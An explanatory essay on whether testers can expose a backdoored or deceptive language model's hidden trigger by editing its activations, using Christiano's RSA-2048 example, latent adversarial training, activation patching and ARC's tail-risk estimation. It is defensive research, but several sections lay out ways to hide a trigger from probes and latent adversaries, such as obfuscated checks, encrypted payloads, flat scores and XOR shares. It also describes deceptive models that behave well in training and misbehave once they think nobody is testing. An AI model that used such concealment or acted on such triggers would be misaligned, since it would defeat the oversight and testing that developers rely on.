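# Whether a trigger condition must pass through a reachable internal representation

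## What is the claim, and why does it matter for triggers that testers cannot produce?

In AI safety, a trigger condition is a test on a model's input that decides whether the model behaves badly. An input that meets the condition is a satisfying input, and the bad behaviour that follows is the payload. A trigger condition and payload that someone deliberately put into a model are called a backdoor, though a model might also acquire such a pair unintentionally. Developers mostly look for hidden bad behaviour by trying inputs and checking the outputs, which works only if they write a satisfying input. For some conditions, nobody knows how to write one, even though a computer can easily check whether a given input meets the condition.

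One proposed remedy is to change the network's internal state instead of its input. A network that acts on a condition must presumably compute whether the condition holds and pass the result to whatever part produces the payload. If testers could find where the network carries that result and set it to "condition met", they would see the payload without needing an input that satisfies the condition. Whether they can do this in general is disputed. If they cannot, a model could pass every test on its inputs and internals and still carry a payload.

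### A check that testers can read but not pass

The standard illustration comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In it, a model holds a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring the number RSA-2048. The model behaves badly when its input contains the solution and behaves well otherwise.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number and the product of two secret primes. The company RSA published it in a public challenge and at one time offered $200,000 for the factors. Checking a proposed factor takes one division, which leaves no remainder if the answer is right. In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Hall describes this as typical of the hard problems that cryptography relies on, which are laborious to solve but easy to check. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes of about the right length, so trying them all is hopeless.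 The best known methods are much more efficient, but they need more computing power than is available even for numbers much shorter than 617 digits.

In adversarial training, an adversary, which may be another model or a team of people, searches at every step for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for whatever the adversary finds. If the adversary finds every bad input, the finished model should have none left. But when Christiano's model is trained this way, the adversary finds no bad inputs, so the payload never fires during training and is never penalised.

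Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly still has no input that activates the trigger, because the mechanism contains RSA-2048 but not its prime factors. The adversary can read the whole mechanism, including the step that compares a product with RSA-2048, and know exactly what would happen if the two matched.

A long clean training record does not help either, although it would if training and deployment inputs came independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calculates the risk that remains after such a record. Suppose the model behaves acceptably with some unknown probability p at each step, and every value of p is equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable training steps, the density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that m further steps in deployment all go well is the average of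 pᵐ under that density, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one failure is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean training steps, the risk is about one in a thousand over a thousand steps of deployment and about one in two over a million. The assumption fails for Christiano's model, because no training input contains the factors while nobody has them, but a deployment input easily could once somebody publishes them.

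### Has anyone factored RSA-2048?

As of 5 December 2026, nobody has published the factors. The largest RSA challenge number with public factors is RSA-896, which has 270 digits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring it with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September and prints both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

At the end of November, rumours spread that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048. The Straits Times reported in *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* that the rumours did not prove true and that no lab had publicly claimed to have done so. Real findings followed within days. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use but would not say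 which. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. None of these announcements included a factorization of RSA-2048.

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, roughly estimates how much work it would take to factor RSA-2048. It starts from the work needed for RSA-896, about 30 years on a single graphics chip, and scales up by the leading term in the running time of the best known classical method, which for a number N grows like exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)). By this estimate, RSA-2048 is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder, or roughly a trillion chip-years. The estimate ignores memory limits and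 lower-order terms, so it supports little more than the conclusion that factoring RSA-2048 is very far out of reach by known methods. It also assumes that nobody finds a better method, and that kind of assumption is harder to rely on in cryptography generally after the first week of December 2026.

Whether a trigger is infeasible to produce depends on the tester. In 2020 a French and American team needed 2,700 years of processor time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, to factor the 829-bit number RSA-250 (*New record set for cryptographic challenge*, 2020). Factoring the larger RSA-896 took about ten days on up to 2,048 graphics chips. If a model were keyed to RSA-896 instead of RSA-2048, a tester with a big lab's idle chips could have unlocked it in a couple of weeks last summer, while a tester with a laptop could not. Today anyone could unlock it by pasting in the two factors that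 Weis published.

Someone planting a backdoor would have little reason to use RSA-2048. They could multiply two primes of their own, build the product into the model and keep the primes. Testers would still be unable to factor the number, but the planter could trigger the payload at any time. The argument doesn't depend on factoring either. If RSA were broken, Christiano's example would need a different puzzle, but it would still work as long as some puzzle of this kind remained too hard to solve.

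### Conditions that are easier to check than to satisfy

Hubinger stated the problem in general form in 2019. Let α be the trigger condition, so that α(x) is true when the input x meets it. The problem arises for any α where checking α(x) for a given x is easier than producing an x for which α(x) holds. Hubinger was concerned with deceptive models, which behave well in training in order to get through it. Such a model would benefit from conditioning its bad behaviour on an α of this kind, but the definition does not require deception and applies equally to a planted backdoor.

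His other examples show how varied these triggers can be. One is α(x) = "the year is 2030". If the trigger only checks for a literal date, it is weak, because a tester can type "2030" into a prompt. But if the model judges the date from the content of the surrounding text, the tester would have to forge text that convincingly appears to come from 2030, which is hard for reasons unrelated to number theory.

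Another is α(x) = "x contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis", the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. Hubinger chose it because nobody then knew whether a satisfying input existed. RSA-2048 is known not to be prime, so a string containing its factors exists, even if nobody can write it down. An adversary that had to demonstrate the existence of a bad input could do so for RSA-2048, but not for the Riemann hypothesis at the time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups declared full confidence in it the next day. The formal version runs to 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with a four-page explanation alongside, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have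 solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Checking it takes much more work than the one division needed to check a factor of RSA-2048, so conditions called "easy to check" also vary in difficulty. Testers can now download the proof and put it in front of a model, so they would have been wrong to rely on this condition staying out of reach, even though it looked permanently so in 2019.

### From inputs to descriptions of inputs

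Christiano's own response was to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input on which the model behaves badly instead of producing one. He calls such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which anyone can write without factoring the number.

He set two requirements for this kind of scheme, which Hubinger quotes. First, it must remain easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input. Second, if the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find that input easily. Unacceptable behavior here doesn't include honest mistakes or failing to do anything useful.

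The two requirements conflict, because any extra freedom for the adversary makes the second easier to meet and the first harder. If the adversary can describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", it will succeed against any model, however well trained, because the description itself specifies the failure. Christiano's framework therefore has to rule out descriptions like that one while allowing descriptions like "an input that contains X".

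Hubinger would replace the hard line with a weighting. The penalty on a model would be the probability that an input fitting the description turns up in deployment, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Far-fetched descriptions would then count for little. If the factors of RSA-2048 had a one in a hundred chance of turning up in deployment, and the model always misbehaved on seeing them, the penalty would be 0.01.

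The second probability is still hard to estimate, because running the model takes an actual input, not just a description such as "an input that contains the factors". Hubinger proposes that a strengthened version of the model, with humans involved at least at the start, should inspect the original and make the estimate. His reason for hope is that a condition the model has no way of testing cannot affect its behaviour. The overseer therefore need only consider conditions the model can test, and an overseer built out of the model should be able to identify those. But it would need good tools for inspecting the model's internals, and those tools would have to work even on a model set up to mislead them.

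ARC has worked on the related problem of estimating how probable a bad case is without producing an example of it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of doing this in a deliberately simple setting, the chance that a model picks one particular next word. Some of the methods search for inputs that make the rare outcome more common. Others extrapolate from the numbers inside the network, which the remedy discussed here also uses.

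### What there is to edit inside a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. One part of each layer, the attention mechanism, moves information from one token's list to another's, and the rest works on each list separately. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a score for every possible next token. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, but current models are far larger.

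Activations, including the residual stream, are the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations depend on the input. Anyone who has the weights can stop the computation partway, say after layer 6 of 12, read every activation, change some of them and run the remaining layers. When the network computes the next token, layers 7 to 12 receive information about the input only through the activations at that point. If the network finishes comparing the product with RSA-2048 by layer 6, layers 7 to 12 can respond to the result only by using those activations.

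A tester might therefore try to write the result in directly. The pattern of activations by which a network carries the result "condition met" to the parts that produce the payload is the trigger state. A search procedure that changes activations instead of inputs, in order to bring out bad behaviour, is a latent adversary, and the limit on how far it may move them is its perturbation budget. (Training a model to behave well while such an adversary is at work is latent adversarial training.)

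An edit to the activations serves the same purpose as a pseudo-input, but it can be run, so testers can observe what the model does instead of judging what it would do. Christiano's two requirements carry over as constraints on the adversary's budget for edits. With no limit, the adversary could overwrite the last layer and make any model output anything, which is the "want to kill everyone" problem again. With too tight a limit, the trigger state may be out of range, in which case the adversary will find no failure.

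### The forum exchange

In a short online discussion of Christiano's example, one commenter suggests giving the adversary some limited ability to modify the model's internals. If the model has a circuit that amounts to "If RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", it should be easy to turn that into "Do bad". The commenter explicitly assumes that truly aligned models are harder to make unaligned than deceptive ones, which are already close to being openly hostile. One could even train a model so that no small modification makes it behave badly.

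The commenter also sees a risk of false alarms, because an aligned model might contain a useful circuit for predicting what a misaligned opponent will do, and the adversary could hijack that circuit.

According to the reply, finding the bad circuit might be possible in practice, but not if the model implements the same check in an arbitrarily obfuscated way. An obfuscated check computes the same function, but no feasible analysis can reveal how it works. In general, telling whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation. With such a check, making the model act as if it had seen the factors might take arbitrarily large changes.

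Another participant adds that there may be no input that meets the condition. For example, a model could misbehave when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeroes. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved that it does.

The first commenter talks about modifying the model, which could mean changing its weights as well as its activations. The difference doesn't matter in the simplest case, where one number carries the result of the check. A tester can hold that number at "yes" by editing the weights that produce it or by overwriting it directly, and the objection applies to both methods.

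### Four claims in one

The optimistic proposal sounds like a single idea and contains four separate claims about the trigger state:

1. Existence: there is one.
2. Compactness: it is small or simple, for instance a single number or a single direction in the residual stream.
3. Findability: a search can find it without a satisfying input.
4. Sufficiency: setting it produces the payload.

The first commenter seems to have in mind a case where all four hold. Some activation c is 1 when the factors are present and 0 otherwise, and the later layers produce the payload when c is 1. Setting c to 1 makes the model misbehave, so even a crude search that tried the activations one at a time would find c.

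The internal state that carries the network's result could exist without being compact, or be compact without being easy to find. The network might carry the result as a pattern over many thousands of activations with no short description. Or the state might be a single direction in the residual stream, simple once identified but hidden until then among astronomically many others. With an input that satisfies the trigger condition, finding the state would be routine: run the model with the factors and without them, and look at the difference. Testers can't make this comparison because they don't have such an input.

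Sufficiency can fail even when the search succeeds. Suppose the network uses the primes as a key to decrypt the instructions that make up its payload. If a tester sets "condition met" without supplying the primes, the network will output gibberish, because the instructions are still encrypted.

The forum reply disputes two items on this list. Its argument about the difficulty of comparing circuits is an objection to findability, and its argument about arbitrarily large changes is an objection to compactness. The reply does not deny that a trigger state exists, so it could be right about the obfuscated model even if every model of that kind has one.

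A trigger state can be "reachable" by an input or by a latent adversary. The trigger state of Christiano's model is reachable by an input, because the two primes exist and typing them in would produce it, but this doesn't help testers who cannot find the primes. To be useful to them, the state must be one that a latent adversary can reach within its perturbation budget and in a feasible amount of searching, starting from inputs that testers can write. A latent adversary can also put a network into states that no input would ever produce. For example, if no text has an all-zero SHA-512 hash, a tester could still set the state of a model with that trigger to "condition met" and watch the payload. The tester would then have found a real mechanism for bad behaviour that no input would ever have set off.

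## What must be true inside any network that acts on a condition?

If a satisfying input exists, so does a trigger state, whatever the network's internal structure. For any layer partway through the network, let a(x) be all the activations at that layer, across every token, when the input is x. Let g be the function the later layers compute from those activations, so that the network's output on x is g(a(x)). Let x* be a satisfying input, such as a text containing the factors of RSA-2048, so that g(a(x*)) is the payload. If we run the network on a harmless input x and replace a(x) with a(x*), the later layers output g(a(x*)), which is the payload.

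In effect, the tester has swapped one run for another halfway through. The argument also holds for an obfuscated check, because it relies only on the later layers getting all their information about the input from these activations. If the payload is longer than one token, the tester has to keep the copied activations in place while the model generates each new token.

Interpretability researchers routinely do this kind of thing, which they call activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. Researchers usually copy only a small part of a layer, to find out where the network holds a piece of information. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and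 "The Colosseum is in", where an experimenter copies the activations for one token at one layer from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris", those activations were sufficient to produce that answer in that context. If it still answers "Rome", the network holds the relevant information somewhere else. Copying the whole layer always works, because the information has nowhere else to be.

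The existence argument also requires a satisfying input, which testers don't have. The list a(x*) is well defined, but the obvious way to compute it is to run the network on the factors. At the first layer, the list is the text of x* in numerical form, so anyone who knew it would know the factors. In later layers, the network may have discarded the digits and kept only the result of the check. Something much simpler than a(x*) might then produce the payload, but the existence argument doesn't establish whether this happens. If no satisfying input exists, as may be the case for the all-zero SHA-512 hash, the argument gives no trigger state.

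### Existence is cheap

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that requiring something inside a network to stand for "condition met" is an empty requirement unless one restricts how the network may encode it. Under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs lead to different activations, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

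Suppose a network only copies text and never multiplies anything. Its activations still contain the digits of any p and q in the input, so a powerful enough map can read off the digits, do the multiplication itself and make it look as if the network represents "pq = RSA-2048". Sutter and colleagues produced the same effect in language models whose weights were still random. The task was to work out which of two named people a sentence refers to. Their maps predicted the effect of swapping activations between runs with 100% accuracy, although the models couldn't do the task. They also found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. So we can learn something about a network from how simple the map is, but not from the mere fact that a map exists.

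Behaviour has the same problem, because a latent adversary that can change the last layer's activations without limit can make any model output almost anything. The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of these activations, and for nearly any token there is a direction in which its score rises faster than all the others. The adversary can force that token by pushing the activations far enough in that direction, then do the same for the next token. The 2022 proposal *Latent Adversarial Training* gives the example of a model that developers want never to output the word "kill", but that such an adversary can always force to do so.

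Changing a model's activations before the last layer can also control its output. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) attacked ordinary language models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He changed the activations, the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, for the first few tokens of the prompt before any later layer had run. By changing the activations of one token, he could determine up to about 100 tokens of output exactly, and this length grew in proportion to the number of tokens he controlled.

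An attacker can control far more bits by editing activations than by choosing text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, whereas 512 activations at 16 bits each carry 8,192. To control each output token in a 70-million-parameter model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens or change about one twenty-fourth of a single token's activations. His scaling law depends on how many numbers the attacker may change, but not on how much each one changes. So an edit to the activations that makes a model write a plan for sabotage is not, on its own, evidence of a backdoor.

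### The smallest edit that works

What might distinguish a backdoored model is how little it takes. Let B be the set of outputs that count as the payload, let δ be a change to the activations at the chosen layer, and let ‖δ‖ be its size. For a model M and a harmless input x, define

ρ(M, x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which g(a(x) + δ) is in B.

Let M₀ be a comparable clean model, with the same architecture and abilities but without the trigger condition and payload. The claim that testers can expose the backdoor from the inside then has content if there is a perturbation budget ε such that

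ρ(M, x) ≤ ε < ρ(M₀, x)

for most of the harmless inputs x that they try. With that budget and a good enough search, a latent adversary would bring out the payload in M and fail in M₀.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) gives a reason to expect the left half of this inequality to hold. A network makes its predictions using compressed, abstract and structured representations of concepts, so attacking those representations could cause a failure without the input that normally triggers it. This argument doesn't settle whether a clean model would resist an attack with the same budget.

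The existence argument bounds ρ(M, x) above by ‖a(x*) − a(x)‖. But this is the distance between the activations of two unrelated texts, and a budget that large would let the adversary replace any prompt with any other. A clean model often has a similar upper bound, because the adversary could copy in the activations from a prompt that asks the model to write out the payload word for word. The backdoored model differs from a clean one only if a much smaller change to its activations also produces the payload.

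Raw sizes can't be compared between models either. Multiplying all the activations at one layer by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes every ρ ten times as large. A fair comparison has to divide ρ by something like the typical distance between a(x) and a(x′) for two ordinary inputs.

How the size of a change is measured also matters. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the standard form, which applies adversarial training's limit on input changes, ε, to changes in a hidden layer. The limit can cap the largest change to any one activation (the L∞ norm), the sum of the sizes of all the changes (L1), or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2).

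A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* describes a case where limiting the change to each activation could fail. Suppose one activation is very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048 and very small otherwise. An adversary that can change each activation only slightly can't switch that one directly. It would have to find small changes to the many activations feeding into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter would instead limit the total change across activations, so the adversary could make one big change or many small ones.

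The reply suggests deriving the cap from the weights. If all weights and inputs are about 1, each layer can multiply the activations by at most its width, so no activation should exceed the width raised to the number of layers. For the smallest GPT-2, that is 768¹², or about 4 × 10³⁴, which is too large to constrain anything in practice. The reply also offers a tighter bound, based on how much each layer can actually stretch its input.

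### A trigger small enough to work by hand

A smaller example uses N = 3233 = 53 × 61 in place of RSA-2048. A small network reads two whole numbers greater than 1, p and q, from its input. It gives the harmless answer a fixed score of 0 and outputs the payload only if the payload scores above 0.

In version one, a unit c equals 1 when pq = N and 0 otherwise, and the payload's score is c − ½. In version two, the network passes on r = (pq − N)² without ever computing a yes or no, and the payload's score is ½ − r. Since r is always a whole number, the payload wins only when r = 0, which means pq = N, so the two versions behave identically on every input.

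| p | q | pq | c (version one) | r (version two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 61 | 3233 | 1 | 0 |
| 53 | 59 | 3127 | 0 | 11,236 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 10,413,529 |
| 2 | 1616 | 3232 | 0 | 1 |

A tester who doesn't know the factors can enter 53 and 59 and then overwrite a value inside the network. In version one, setting c to 1 triggers the payload. Version two has no "yes" unit to switch on, but its trigger state is r = 0, so changing r from 11,236 to 0 works just as well. A tester who tried turning up each unit in turn would find c but miss r, because r has to go down.

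In version one, a change of just over ½ is enough whatever the input. In version two, the change must be just over r − ½, which is more than ten million if the tester starts from 2 and 3. But the tester can choose a starting point with a smaller r. The product of 2 and 1616 differs from N by one, so r = 1 and a change of just over ½ is enough. Because RSA-2048 is odd, the tester can do the same there without factoring it, by starting from 2 and half of the number just below it. A search for the smallest edit should therefore vary the harmless input as well as the edit.

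Now suppose the adversary can only reach the layer before, which holds p and q themselves. In this network it doesn't have to factor N, because factoring is hard only if the factors must be whole numbers, and activations need not be. If p stays at 2 and q changes from 1616 to 1616.5, the product is exactly 3233. A network that held p and q as binary digits and rejected anything between 0 and 1 would prevent this, and then the commenter's worry about edits as hard as factoring would apply.

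A short route can still be hard to find. In version two, the payload's score rises steadily as r falls, so a search that follows the slope moves directly toward r = 0. Changing the score to max(0, 1 − r) − ½ leaves the network's behavior the same on every input but makes the score flat for all r above 1, so a search starting at r = 11,236 has no slope to follow.

In both versions, the weights already contain the payload, and the later layers need only a "condition met" signal to produce it. That signal is not enough if the payload depends on information found only in inputs that meet the condition.

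### When a harmless model fails the test

The forum commenter who proposed editing a model's internals also worried that this would flag useful abilities. For example, a harmless model that defends a computer network has to predict what an intruder would do next, and some of its activations carry that prediction to the layers that choose a defence. If a latent adversary copies the prediction into the place where the model holds its own next action, the model attacks. The edit may be small, and perhaps no input would have the same effect.

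Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is a general hazard of overwriting activations. They tested three popular methods, and all of them pushed networks into states outside the range that real inputs produce. Copying only some of the values from a real state can also do this. For example, if the natural states for some category fill a circle, combining the first coordinate of a state at its right-hand edge with the second coordinate of a state at the top gives a point about 41% further from the centre than any natural state. The whole-layer copy in the existence argument avoids this because it reproduces a state that a real input produces.

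States outside the natural range can activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. In their worked example, a small circuit sorts inputs into classes A and B using three units. Real class-A inputs activate the first unit or the second, and no real input activates the third. The experimenter takes the average difference between the two classes and adds it to a class-B state, which is a standard way of turning a B into an A. The circuit then answers "A", but for one of the two class-B inputs, the answer comes entirely from the third unit. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the circuit uses this route to recognise real class-A inputs.

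A small ρ(M, x) can mean that the model has a backdoor, that it has a useful ability in an awkward place, or that the edit has activated something irrelevant.

### Comparing with a clean model

A clean model M₀ with the same abilities should also contain the machinery for predicting intruders. The inequality includes M₀ because, if the same budget also succeeds against it, the alarm was detecting that machinery.

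The best evidence that the comparison can work comes from image classifiers. A typical backdoor makes an image classifier assign any image with a certain pattern on it to one target class. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) perturbed the neurons of backdoored and benign classifiers within the same limit. The backdoored ones always made more errors on clean images and tended to misclassify them as the target class. A benign classifier trained on unbalanced data had almost the same error rate as the original benign one, so the difference is unlikely to come from the imbalance that planting a backdoor can cause in the training data.

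*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) comes closest to measuring ρ. For each class, it computes the smallest change to the internal activations, by L2 norm, that forces the classifier to output that class. The target class needed a markedly smaller change than any other class under every attack in the study. This compares classes within one model, so a tester doesn't need a clean version of the model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses an even cruder method, feeding random noise into the later layers and checking whether the outputs concentrate on one class.

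In the 2025 work, a class's score is the number of standard deviations it lies from the average for that model. On a dataset with ten classes, the target classes generally scored below −2, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest score in a clean model was −2.45. With 200 classes, one will look suspicious by chance, so the threshold has to differ between datasets.

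Attacks on the input give less consistent results. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) perturbed images to make backdoored classifiers misclassify them, without aiming for a particular class. More than 40% of the wrong answers were the backdoor's target class, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over nine wrong classes. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran the same kind of test and found the target class among the least common answers. It also notes that an attack aimed at the target class may succeed by finding an ordinary adversarial example unrelated to the backdoor. An attack on activations could mislead in the same way, which is another reason to consider the size of the edit as well as whether it succeeds.

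This is harder to apply to language models. A tester can rank all ten or 200 of a classifier's possible answers, but with a language model the tester must guess roughly what the payload is before measuring how easily the model can be made to produce it. Testers also usually lack an equally capable clean model for comparison, because a developer who had one and knew it was clean would release it instead. The triggers in these studies were also image patterns, which are easy to produce once known. The studies show that a backdoor can leave a short route to the payload, but not that every backdoor must.

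### Tightening the budget

Another reply is to forbid edits that would succeed even against a harmless model. *Latent Adversarial Training* proposes keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. If the adversary still succeeds every time, even against models known to be harmless, the limits are too loose. Developers would find suitable limits by experimenting on small models, on the guess that extreme edits look much the same in large ones.

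Such limits would rule out the crudest false alarms, but they might not rule out the intruder-prediction case, where the edit is small and far from the output.

A more refined limit would keep the adversary close to states that real inputs produce. Grant and colleagues tried this by penalising edited states for their distance from the average of natural states with the intended values. In a synthetic test, the penalty cut a measure of the gap between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. They warn that a smaller gap makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

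Triggers that testers can't produce create a worse problem, because the method needs examples of natural states in which the condition is met. In version one of the 3233 network, scaled up to RSA-2048, c is 0 in every run that testers can make. The state c = 1 lies outside everything they have observed, just as a hidden pathway does, so a strict rule about staying near observed states would exclude the state they are looking for. In version two, r = 0 lies right next to r = 1, which testers can produce, so the same rule would let the adversary use r = 0. Two networks that behave identically can thus get opposite results.

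To testers, c and a hidden pathway look alike because both stay inactive on every input they try and cause harm when switched on by hand. But a real input could switch on c, and not the hidden pathway. To tell them apart, testers have to trace how the network computes c and see that it compares a product with RSA-2048.

### Weighting states by how likely they are

Testers could let the adversary reach any state and discount the unlikely ones, instead of setting a hard limit. Hubinger proposed this for descriptions of inputs in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and the same idea applies to activations. If the model attacks only when its prediction of an intruder appears in the wrong place, and that very rarely happens, testers should give the alarm almost no weight.

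The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how one might compute such weights. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the first layer's activations by a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations. It then computes how the next layer changes that distribution, approximates again, and repeats this through to the output, which gives an estimated probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active one time in a hundred independently of the others, the estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰.

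The centre argues that such estimates could be rough and still separate deceptive models from benign ones. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model won't take them by accident, but a deceptive model takes them deliberately whenever it wrongly concludes that nobody is testing it. The estimates no longer separate the two if the system that classifies actions as catastrophic raises false alarms more often than deceptive models make that mistake.

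The experiments so far are on a much smaller scale. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from ARC, compares methods for estimating the probability of rare next tokens. Searching for inputs worked better than extrapolating from activations, and both beat plain sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no example and returns an estimate of zero.

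The paper's own method works on the activations just before the output. It fits a distribution to ordinary activations, keeps the samples that come closest to producing the rare token, spreads them out again while staying near the fitted distribution, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept at each step gives the probability, so nine steps that each keep a tenth would give one in a billion. An adversary who could set this layer's activations without limit could always produce the token, but in this method very improbable activations add almost nothing to the total probability.

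In models with one and four layers, the new method beat the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method tends to overestimate, so it is the better choice when missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm. Neither method handles c, because a distribution fitted to runs in which c is always 0 has no spread along c and so gives c = 1 no weight.

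The Alignment Research Center identifies a deeper problem with distributions over activations. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers agree. They always do, but an estimator that can't analyze the function treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time. It therefore gives weight to states in which the answers disagree, which no input could produce. Setting r to 0 while leaving p = 53 and q = 59 in place also creates a state that no input could produce.

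Restricting an estimator to states that some input could produce is no better. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of K inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it is 1 would be 1/(2K). But the restricted estimator can't give a positive answer without in effect establishing that the one input exists, so it will generally answer zero. That answer is wrong for triggers that nobody can produce, which is where the error matters most.

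The centre hopes to avoid this problem by estimating from general properties of a problem. Take a logical formula made of C clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. A random assignment of true and false satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so a first guess at the probability that it satisfies the whole formula is (7/8)^C, or about 1.6 in a million for 100 clauses. This guess is good for a randomly chosen formula but bad for one that training selected to be satisfiable. Training used information about the formula to make that selection, and the centre hopes an estimator could gather the same information with a similar amount of computation.

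For RSA-2048, the information that matters is mostly outside the network. A random text has essentially no chance of containing the factors. It is far more likely that somebody will publish them and a user will then paste them into a prompt, but no distribution fitted to activations will reveal how likely that is. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a deceptive system might pick a cryptographic puzzle because it expects people to solve it. To weight that possibility properly, the estimator would need as much information about the system's future inputs as the system has.

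## Can the check be spread out or mixed with ordinary features?

The small factoring network kept the result of its check in one place, the unit c or the number r. A real network might spread the result over hundreds of activations, or store it in activations that also represent ordinary features. How well this hides a payload depends on whether a tester wants to read the trigger state or set it.

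Reading the state means working out from the activations whether the condition is met, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Setting the state means changing the activations so that the later layers respond as if the condition were met. Testers can do this by steering, which adds the same vector to the activations on every input, or with a latent adversary, which searches for a separate change for each input. Monitoring a deployed model requires reading the state, but testers looking for a payload before release only need to set it, which they can do without knowing which value means the condition is met.

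### Spreading a signal thinly

Suppose a payload appears once a signal inside a network rises by 4. If a single neuron (one of the numbers in a layer) carries the signal, the adversary has to raise that neuron by 4. If the network instead spreads the signal evenly over 16 neurons, each has to rise by 1. The Euclidean length of the edit (its L2 norm) is still √(16 × 1²) = 4.

Spreading the check this way is equivalent to rotating the axes along which we measure the activations. A rotation doesn't change any lengths or the steepness of the slope that a gradient-based search follows. Spreading does make the check harder to find for a tester who raises one neuron at a time, because raising one of the 16 neurons by 1 moves the signal only a sixteenth of the way.

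Other ways of measuring the perturbation budget give different answers.

| What the budget limits | Signal in 1 neuron | Signal in 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the edit | 4 | 4 |
| Largest change to any one neuron | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of all the changes | 4 | 16 |
| Number of neurons changed | 1 | 16 |

A cap on the change to each neuron therefore makes a spread-out signal easier to reach, while a cap on the number of neurons makes it harder. One proposal mentioned earlier would let the adversary alter only about 10% of a layer. If the signal were spread evenly over the whole layer, the adversary could still move it far enough, but the edit would have to be √10 (about three) times as long as one that could use every neuron.

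### Shares and votes

Cryptography offers a more thorough way to hide a result. Let b be 1 if the condition is met and 0 if it isn't. The network computes two bits that look random, for example from irrelevant details of the text, and sets a third so that b is the exclusive-or of all three. These bits are called shares, and b is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The patterns 001, 010, 100 and 111 therefore mean "met", and 000, 011, 101 and 110 mean "not met".

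Whatever b is, each share has a 50% chance of being 1, and any two shares take their four possible patterns equally often, so one or two shares carry no information about b. The four "met" patterns and the four "not met" patterns both average to (½, ½, ½), so subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector of zero. A linear classifier given all three shares can get at most six of the eight patterns right, and its advantage over guessing shrinks as the number of shares grows.

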